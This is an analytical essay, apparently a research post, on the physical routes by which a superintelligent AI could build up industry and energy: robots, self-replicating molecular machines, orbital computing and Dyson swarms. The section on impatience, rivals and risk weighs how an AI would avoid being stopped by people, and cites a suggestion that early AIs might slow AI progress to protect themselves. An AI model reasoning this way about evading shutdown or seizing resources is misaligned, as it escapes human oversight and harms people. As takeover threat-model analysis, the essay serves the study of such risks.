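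Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, so chips would probably run short first. One commenter suggested making chips with electron beams, which is much slower than the usual optical method but may need simpler machines. Human supply chains are complicated partly because companies try to keep costs low, but an AI might accept high costs for a simpler chain. Nobody in the discussion worked out what the simplest complete supply chain would contain, so waiting until robots could run the existing one looks much safer for the AI.

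### Forethought's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought puts the two routes in sequence. In it, AIs first direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally very small machines take over production. Davidson and MacAskill use the same three phases in their podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*

In the first stage, workers might wear phones or other sensors so that an AI could watch and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers could also double as office jobs disappeared. Together, these changes would increase physical output roughly tenfold, and the AI would have skilled manual labour without waiting for robots. But producing ten times as much would also take far more ore, electricity and machinery,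 which advising workers wouldn't provide. The estimate is better understood as how much labour could produce if the supply of everything else grew as fast.

Robots come second because physical skills are harder to automate than office work. AI can learn office work from plentiful documents and screen recordings, but data about physical tasks is expensive to collect. Nanotechnology comes last. Once robot production reached its limits, designers would keep shrinking the machines because smaller ones are faster to build. Davidson and Hadshar add that some kinds of research may not speed up until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments.

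The order of the first two stages is convincing, since the first needs hardly any new hardware. It is less certain that the third must come after them. The advantages of small machines would give an AI reason to develop them from the start, and nothing in the argument shows that robots must reach their limits first. Davidson and Hadshar accept this, and say that growth could be faster if AI developed advanced nanotechnology without an industrial explosion first.

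In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. AIs could shorten this period by designing the robots and managing the people who build them.

### Does the order matter?

*If Drexler Is Wrong*, whose writer admits to knowing little physics, argues that an AI could replace human civilisation quickly by any of several methods. It says something like Drexler's proposal will probably work, because an argument against it would have to rule out an enormous number of possible designs. If it doesn't work, an AI could engineer organisms that build large machines. DNA can store about 215 petabytes per gram, so a species could carry the plans for a nuclear power plant or a chip factory. If that fails too, the AI could use self-copying factories such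 as Carl Feynman's, which would take a few years.

*Building the Everything Machine*, an earlier article in GOOD magazine, similarly argued that self-replicating units from synthetic biology or robotics could let a superintelligence bypass human industry. Its example is RepRap, a 3D printer from the University of Bath that can supposedly print nearly all of its own parts and needs people only to assemble them. In practice, it prints the plastic parts, while the motors, electronics and metal rods come from ordinary suppliers.

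The same gap weakens the writer's last fallback. One commenter asks why anyone should expect a replicator that outgrows industry to appear without a long period first of machines that copy most of themselves but need some processed inputs. Someone in the discussion guesses that a machine shop would take about five years to reproduce its own contents, even leaving out the electronics and the hardest cutting tools. Feynman starts from one year and calculates a doubling time of five weeks. If the rest of his calculation is right, starting from five years would give a doubling time of about six months. The indifference argument therefore makes a fairly good case that an AI could eventually do without people, but a much weaker one about how long that would take.

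### An illustration of overtaking

The following illustration uses assumed round numbers. Suppose that everything people have made weighs 10^15 kilograms (kg) and that industry doubles this mass every year. A replicator starts with a mass m of 1 kg. If M is the mass of human-made things, and d and D are the doubling times of the replicator and of industry, the replicator overtakes industry after a time

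t = log₂(M/m) / (1/d − 1/D)

If they double weekly, the replicator and its copies reach 10^15 kg after about 50 weeks. Industry has doubled once by then, so they need one more week to catch up. Starting from one gram would add about ten weeks and starting from one tonne would subtract about ten, so the starting size matters little once such a replicator exists.

| Replicator's doubling time | Time to overtake industry |
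| --- | --- |
| 1 day | 50 days |
| 1 week | 51 weeks |
| 5 weeks | 5.3 years |
| 3 months | 17 years |
| 6 months | 50 years |

Drexler and Phoenix calculate that nanofactories could double in hours. Doubling every week would be slower, but nobody has built anything that achieves even that. If doubling took three months or more, the existing industrial base would be a decisive advantage for a long time.

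Energy use is a better measure of power than mass, because most of the mass people have made is concrete, gravel and brick. If each kilogram takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make, as Freitas assumes, a population of replicators that doubles weekly needs about 115 watts per kilogram. Its energy use would overtake industry's in week 38, when it weighed only about 260 million tonnes.

Industry would have limited room to grow in response. By Binder's figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, solar power on all of the Earth's land would supply about 6,000 TW, a little over eight doublings from today's 18 TW. If the replicators ran on the same sunlight, they would reach this limit in about week 46. Which route comes first therefore depends on whether an AI could finish developing the replicators at least 46 weeks before industry filled the land.

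| Industry's doubling time | Industry reaches the land limit | Longest development time that lets replicators get there first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 8 months | 5.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 1 year | 8.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 2 years | 17 years | 16 years |

The first two rows use the range from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, and the last is somewhat slower than the 17 months Binder calculates for an all-electric economy with today's solar panels. All four leave out the slow start, which would give molecular research a few more years. The laboratory evidence supports a development time of several years better than one of a few weeks, and several years falls in the middle of this range. The calculation therefore can't show which route would come first without a better estimate of development time, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*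 says almost nobody is working on such estimates.

### Weak points in the illustration

The replicators could not reach 10^15 kg in a year. At 100 MJ per kilogram, doubling weekly at that mass would take about 115,000 TW, more than half the sunlight that reaches the Earth. On land, growth would stop being exponential in week 46, and the remaining mass would take another six months to build. Stored chemical energy wouldn't solve the problem, because the waste heat would be more than ten times the amount that would warm the surface by 4 °C in Freitas's simple model.

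Feedstock would also be a problem. The atmosphere contains slightly less than 10^15 kg of carbon, so replicators made mostly of carbon would use all of it and still need more. They would also have to use rock or seawater.

These limits take effect too late to give conventional industry much of an advantage. In week 38, the replicators would have used only about 0.03% of the carbon in the air and would be generating about as much heat as human industry does.

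Steady growth is a more doubtful assumption, because the replicators would have to keep doubling every week for most of a year while they spread into new places. If they started at one site and the Earth's land were a single flat disc, their front would have to advance nonstop at about 12 kilometres per hour to go from covering half the land to covering all of it in a week. Shipping copies ahead would avoid this, but then the replicators would depend on vehicles. If such delays stretched the average doubling time to five weeks, the replicators would take more than five years to overtake industry's mass, instead of one.

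### Research that depends on industry

The comparison also treats development time as fixed, although industrial growth could shorten it. Suppose a project needs 30 years' worth of experiments at today's laboratory capacity. If that capacity doubled every year and the experiments could all run in parallel, the project would take about four and a half years. A project that needs one year's worth would take nine months instead of twelve. This gives an AI a strong reason to build industry first if it expects a long research programme, but not if it expects a short one. Extra laboratories also don't help when each experiment has to wait for the last.

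MacAskill and Moorhouse model research effort as a weighted product of thinking and laboratories. They give thinking a weight of 70%, based on labour's share of US research spending. In their conservative scenario, the amount of AI thinking grows fivefold each year. Doubling laboratories and equipment every year would then raise the long-run pace of technological progress by less than a fifth.

This suggests that an AI needn't wait for much industrial growth, but the formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments, which is the point in dispute. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic model, in which a growing share of the remaining work consists of experiments that must run one after another. Even a ten-million-fold increase in research effort then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, so 60 years of research would take between four and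 five years. It could take longer, because the model leaves out the tendency for discoveries to get harder as a field advances.

### Impatience, rivals and risk

Moderate impatience would change the choice only slightly. Suppose the AI had to choose a single route, industry doubled every year, and the AI cared only about how much energy it collected. Molecular manufacturing would be the better choice if development took less than about six years. If the AI gave each year half the weight of the year before, that limit would fall only to about five years, because the replicators would multiply the energy supply so quickly once they worked. Only an AI that cared mainly about the next few months would have a clear reason to skip the research and rely on existing factories.

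The risk of being stopped matters more. Suppose an AI could either spend eight years building industry until it was secure, or stake everything on a two-year molecular project that would ruin it if it failed. If people or rival AIs had a 20% chance each year of ending its plans, it would have a 17% chance of lasting eight years and a 64% chance of lasting two. The project would then be the better choice if its chance of success were above 26%. If the yearly risk were only 2%, that threshold would rise to 89%. In practice, a failed project might waste only time and money, so the AI could pursue it while building industry, unless the research itself alarmed people.

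Rivals can also push an AI towards industry, since factories produce useful goods, including weapons, from the start. In a podcast interview with Moorhouse, Binder argues that competition makes restraint over growth unstable. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a country that waived its permitting rules and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an economy twice the size of a rival's could give its owner the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology. If so, a few years of faster industrial growth could decide a contest before anyone completed molecular manufacturing. Rivalry would also make huge robot factories look normal, so their visibility would be less of a disadvantage.

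How much risk an AI accepts depends on how it values resources. If it valued them in direct proportion to their amount, it would prefer a 10% chance of 20 units to a guaranteed single unit. If value rose only with the square root of the amount, the gamble would be worth less than half as much as the guarantee. A patient AI has another reason for caution, because it could probably develop molecular manufacturing later anyway. A head start of a few years would add little to a very long future, and the AI would lose that whole future if it were shut down.

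A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong* suggests that early AIs would see a stronger superintelligence as a threat to themselves as well as to people, and might use their influence to slow AI progress, possibly for many years. If molecular manufacturing needed a more capable designer than these early AIs, it would be delayed, while existing robots could keep building factories.

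## What would it build on in the long run?

By the estimates so far, industry that doubled every year would cover the Earth's land with solar collectors in less than ten years, and replicators that doubled every week would do it in less than a year. An AI with an open-ended goal would still have use for more energy, but on Earth it would run into a limit that applies to every energy source and every kind of machine.

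### Waste heat on Earth

Almost all the energy that machines use turns into heat, and a planet can only lose heat by radiating it into space. A surface at temperature T radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is in kelvins and σ is 5.67×10⁻⁸. The Earth absorbs about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts (W) of sunlight and radiates the same amount. If its radiation simply rises with the fourth power of the surface temperature, an extra H watts of heat warms the average surface from 288 K (15 °C) to

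T = 288 × (1 + H / 1.2×10¹⁷)^(1/4)

An extra 6 PW of heat would warm the Earth by about 3.5 °C. An extra 120 PW would raise the average temperature to 69 °C, and 220 PW would raise it to the boiling point of water. In Freitas's simple model, it would take about 1.5 times as much heat to cause the same small warming. The real limits are lower, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

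People would die long before that, but some machines can run much hotter. Even if the Earth's whole surface glowed at 1,000 K, it would radiate only 2.9×10¹⁹ W, about 13 million times less than the Sun. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* includes boiling the oceans as coolant in its list of technologies. Boiling them away would absorb roughly 3.6×10²⁷ joules, as much as the Sun gives off in ten seconds, and the steam would then trap more heat.

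An AI that wanted much more energy would therefore have to leave the planet. About 1.7×10¹⁷ W of sunlight reaches the Earth, while the Sun gives off 3.8×10²⁶ W, which is about two billion times as much, or 31 doublings.

### Computing in orbit

Companies have started planning to use conventional engineering for solar-powered computing in space. In January 2026 the rocket company SpaceX applied to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. SpaceX called this the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the power of its star, according to a notice from the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026). The FCC approved the plan on 25 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Objectors, including Amazon's satellite business and the American Astronomical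 Society, raised concerns that included collisions and failed disposal of satellites.

SpaceX's orbital data center constellation would be a very small first step toward using the Sun's full output. Each satellite would use up to 250 kilowatts, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A million of them at full power would use 250 gigawatts, slightly less than the average output of the world's solar panels today. That figure would have to double about 50 times to match the Sun's output. Low orbits don't have room for many of those doublings, because a disc that extended 1,000 kilometres beyond the Earth's edge would catch only about a third more sunlight than the Earth does. Further growth would need orbits much farther out, and eventually around the Sun.

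Google's plans are at a similar stage. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 81 satellites that are linked by light beams and fly within a kilometre of the cluster's centre. Google launched its first test satellite on 1 October 2026. Its four AI chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to cool down (Scripps News, *Could AI data centers run in space?*). Travis Beals, who leads the project, called it "a very minimal test" (Mediasat, *Google sends prototype satellite for space data centers into orbit*, 2026). Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027.

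The main attraction of orbit is sunlight. Google says that a panel in the right orbit can generate up to eight times as much power as one on the ground. The main difficulty is again heat, since a satellite has no air or water to carry it away. Cooling one megawatt of computers takes about 13,000 square feet (1,200 square metres) of radiator, according to *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026). The σT⁴ formula gives about the same area for a panel that radiates from both sides near room temperature. The solar panels for the same megawatt would cover a larger area, about 3,000 square metres at 25% efficiency, so the size of the radiators doesn't rule the idea out. But radiators are heavy, which makes them expensive to launch.

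Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that launch prices may fall to $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. At $200 per kilogram, launching the 500-kilogram computer that Nvidia plans to send into space in 2027 (UNN's *Nvidia and SpaceX are preparing to send a supercomputer into space*) would cost $100,000, plus the cost of launching its solar panels and radiators. Saxena quotes a satellite-computing executive who says that computing in orbit costs far more today than computing on the ground.

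### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for capturing most of the Sun's output comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to know how easily a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, so the paper is about humans and aliens rather than AI. But the plan relies on full automation, because they assume that machines can do any possible task. They also assume that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does.

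The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and mass drivers, long electromagnetic launchers that throw material into space. Factories turn half of this material into mirrors and other collectors, which orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and beam their power back to the planet to launch more material. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors around a star.

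Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off Mercury, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest is used for refining or lost. They allow five years to turn each batch of material into working solar collectors. On these assumptions, Mercury would be completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass would leave in the last four years.

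The five-year processing time largely determines the timetable. If the swarm uses half of Mercury's mass, each square metre weighs 3.9 kilograms and takes about 700 MJ to make. Sunlight at that distance is strong enough for a square metre to deliver 3,000 W, so it generates that much energy in under three days. With a five-year delay, the formula used earlier for construction delays gives a long-run doubling time of eight and a half months and a total of about 36 years, close to the published figure. If processing took one year instead, the total would fall to about ten years.

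Heat makes this timetable doubtful. Lifting all of Mercury's material into space takes 1.8×10³⁰ joules. Over four years, that averages 190 megawatts per square metre of the planet's surface, but ground at 1,000 K can radiate only 0.06 megawatts per square metre. If all the waste heat had to radiate from the ground, even launchers that wasted only 1% of their energy would need well over a century. Hot material could carry some heat away as it left, but the launchers would then have to handle hot loads, and nearly all the refining would have to happen in space. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling Mercury's core but not the heat from the work itself.

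A lighter swarm would avoid much of this problem. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors could average half a millimetre of iron, but they expect the reflecting film to be about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with stiffer struts to support it. Iron that thin weighs 8 grams per square metre, about the same as Drexler's proposed solar sheet. Even at 100 grams per square metre, the weight of Binder's film, the swarm would need only about 1% of Mercury's mass.

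### Which steps need molecular manufacturing?

| Step | Conventional version | What molecular manufacturing could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mining and lifting | Automated mines and mass drivers | Faster copying of equipment |
| Collecting sunlight | Iron mirrors and heat engines | Lighter or longer-lasting collectors |
| Launching probes | Electromagnetic launchers | Little that the plan depends on |
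| Starting again elsewhere | A 500-tonne replicator | A 30-gram replicator |

None of the work at Mercury requires machines that place single atoms. The energy allowance is generous for ordinary refining, leaving about 160 MJ for each kilogram of finished collector, several times what it takes to make a kilogram of steel today. Some of the surplus could go into building the mines and factories, which the published assumptions don't count separately.

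For the probes, however, Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram replicator that could land on an asteroid and build everything else from there. They base this on biology, since an acorn can weigh a gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns. An artificial version would need something like molecular manufacturing or very advanced bioengineering. Their alternative is Freitas's 1980 design for a self-copying probe, whose 500-tonne replicator would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly.

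With the small replicators and fusion rockets to slow them on arrival, each probe would weigh 15 tonnes at launch, nearly all of it fuel. Sending two at 80% of the speed of light to each of 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the swarm's power, the figure in the paper's title. With 500-tonne replicators, it would take 11,400 years, which Armstrong and Sandberg still call insignificant on a cosmic scale. They consider their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the plan.

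### Limits on collectors around a star

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculates how much any such swarm could do. It can't store energy for long, because the Sun's output would soon tear it apart, so it has to radiate away as much as it receives. For a complete shell, the largest share of starlight that can do useful work is

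η = 1 − √(R☉/R)

where R☉ is the radius of the Sun and R the radius of the shell. A bigger shell has more surface to radiate from, so it stays cooler and wastes less. The limit is 89% at Mercury's distance and, by Wright's estimate, roughly 95% at the Earth's. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors and heat engines turn 33% into useful power, so perfect technology at the same distance would less than triple their output.

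Adding more material than that brings very little. Wright calculates that halving the wasted share of the energy takes 16 times as much mass. For computers that work at the Landauer limit for erasing bits, doubling the mass adds only about 20% to the speed, because the shell is then colder and each erasure takes slightly less energy. By his formula, a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits per second. Reversible computers might do more computation with the same energy because they avoid most erasures.

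While collectors are scarce, they work best as close to the Sun as they can survive, because the stronger light more than makes up for their lower efficiency there. Lightweight collectors are most useful at this stage, when each kilogram saved means more power. Once the swarm of collectors catches most of the Sun's light, lighter ones still save material but add little energy.

A "Matrioshka brain" is a hypothetical computer made of nested shells around a star, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright finds that extra shells bring no benefit to computers operating at the Landauer limit. They could help computers that use far more energy than the limit requires, as today's chips do, because the same energy can do work again at a lower temperature. In his example, five shells between 1,000 K and 10 K could do about 3.6 times as much work as the star's output. Nesting therefore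 makes more sense for conventional computers than for nearly perfect molecular ones.

### Getting more energy from the same mass

Collecting starlight is a very inefficient way to use a star's mass. At its present brightness, the Sun would turn only about 0.03% of its mass into light over the next five billion years. The table compares this with other energy sources. The fission and deuterium–tritium figures come from Armstrong and Sandberg, and the others follow from standard physics.

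| Source | Share of mass turned into energy | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunlight over five billion years | 0.03% of the Sun | Collectors exist, but no swarm |
| Fission of uranium-235 | 0.09% of the fuel | Commercial reactors |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 0.4% of the fuel | Experiments, no power plants |
| Fusion of ordinary hydrogen into helium | 0.7% of the fuel | Happens in stars, no practical reactor |
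| Matter spiralling into a black hole | 6% to 42% of the matter | Astronomers see it, nobody can build it |
| Radiation from a tiny black hole | Up to 100% | Never observed |

The fusion reactors that Yudkowsky and Soares mention would get their hydrogen by "star lifting", or pulling gas out of a star. About 70% of the Sun is hydrogen, and fusing all of it would release about 0.5% of the Sun's mass as energy, roughly 15 times what sunlight would provide over five billion years, or about four doublings. A swarm of solar collectors would catch most of the energy from fusion in the middle of a star as light, although Yudkowsky and Soares describe that energy as wasted. The gain from star lifting comes from burning hydrogen that the Sun would otherwise leave unused for billions of years, and from choosing when to burn it.

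Lifting all that gas would take less than 0.1% of the energy it could release, but even with the Sun's entire output, the work would take almost 50 million years. The reactors are a bigger uncertainty. Ordinary hydrogen fuses so slowly that a cubic metre at the centre of the Sun produces only about 300 watts. A useful reactor would have to use a different reaction or reach much more extreme conditions.

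Gas spiralling into a black hole heats up and glows, and could yield 8 to 60 times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen fusion. The yield is highest if the black hole spins very fast. The nearest known black hole is more than 1,500 light years away, and nobody has a credible design for a power station around it. A tiny artificial black hole should in theory radiate away its whole mass, but no one knows how to make one. One of a million tonnes would give off hundreds of terawatts, but it would be hundreds of times smaller than a proton and so extremely hard to feed.

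### What a delay would cost

An agent that values distant years as much as near ones would lose almost nothing by waiting. Each year without a swarm wastes about one five-billionth of the Sun's remaining light. The expansion of the universe also carries galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes, which travel at 99% of the speed of light, could reach about 4 billion galaxies, up to 13 billion light years away. A year's delay shortens that range by about one light year, so the probes would reach roughly one fewer galaxy.

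Total yield would therefore matter far more than speed. A thousand years of research would be worthwhile if it improved the use of the Sun's energy by one part in a million. Such an agent could start with iron mirrors and switch to molecular machinery later, or wait until it could remove matter from stars (star lifting). It would have little reason to fuse hydrogen before it had a good use for the energy.

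Even mild impatience changes this. An agent that cared 1% less about each successive year would value a result in a thousand years at less than a ten-thousandth of the same result today. So it would use whatever energy it could get in the next century or two, and sunlight is much easier to get than energy from a black hole.

Competition could also make a patient agent hurry. At Armstrong and Sandberg's long-run growth rate, a rival that started five years earlier would have more than a hundred times as much power as the agent until the rival ran out of sunlight or material. The rival could move its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. MacAskill and Moorhouse list races for resources in space among the challenges that fast AI progress would bring, and they recommend early work on the law of property claims there. Without an enforceable agreement, an AI would have a strong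 reason to start with whichever technology worked first.

Armstrong and Sandberg similarly argue that even a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might send probes to them, because a rival could take those galaxies and use their resources against it. Each side can expect the other to reason the same way, so neither can safely leave the galaxies unclaimed.

But claiming resources quickly doesn't require using them quickly. The economist Robin Hanson argues that colonists who spread in short hops would evolve to expand fast and leave nothing useful behind. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that probes sent directly to distant galaxies would need only about two generations of copying to reach every star, so they would have little chance to evolve this way. The first to arrive could guard the resources and save most of them for later.

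### Would the choice of route still matter?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would eventually run close to the physical limits, although they consider the particular technologies in their book speculative. They add that it doesn't matter much exactly how close it would get. Their prediction is plausible for an agent that lasts a long time, has no equal rivals and keeps wanting more. Such an agent could try both nanotechnology and conventional energy and manufacturing, then keep whatever worked best, so the machines it started with would have little effect on the ones it ended with.

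A superintelligence would not use every resource at close to the physical limits. Wright expects Dyson swarms to be fairly warm, with efficiencies in the tens of percent, because each further gain in efficiency takes so much more material. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, might prefer to make them from the extra material.

If some part of molecular manufacturing can't work, more time won't make it possible. A superintelligence could still capture a large share of the Sun's output with mirrors and heat engines. It would lose more in computing, unless some other technology could come as close to the physical limits as the proposed molecular computers.
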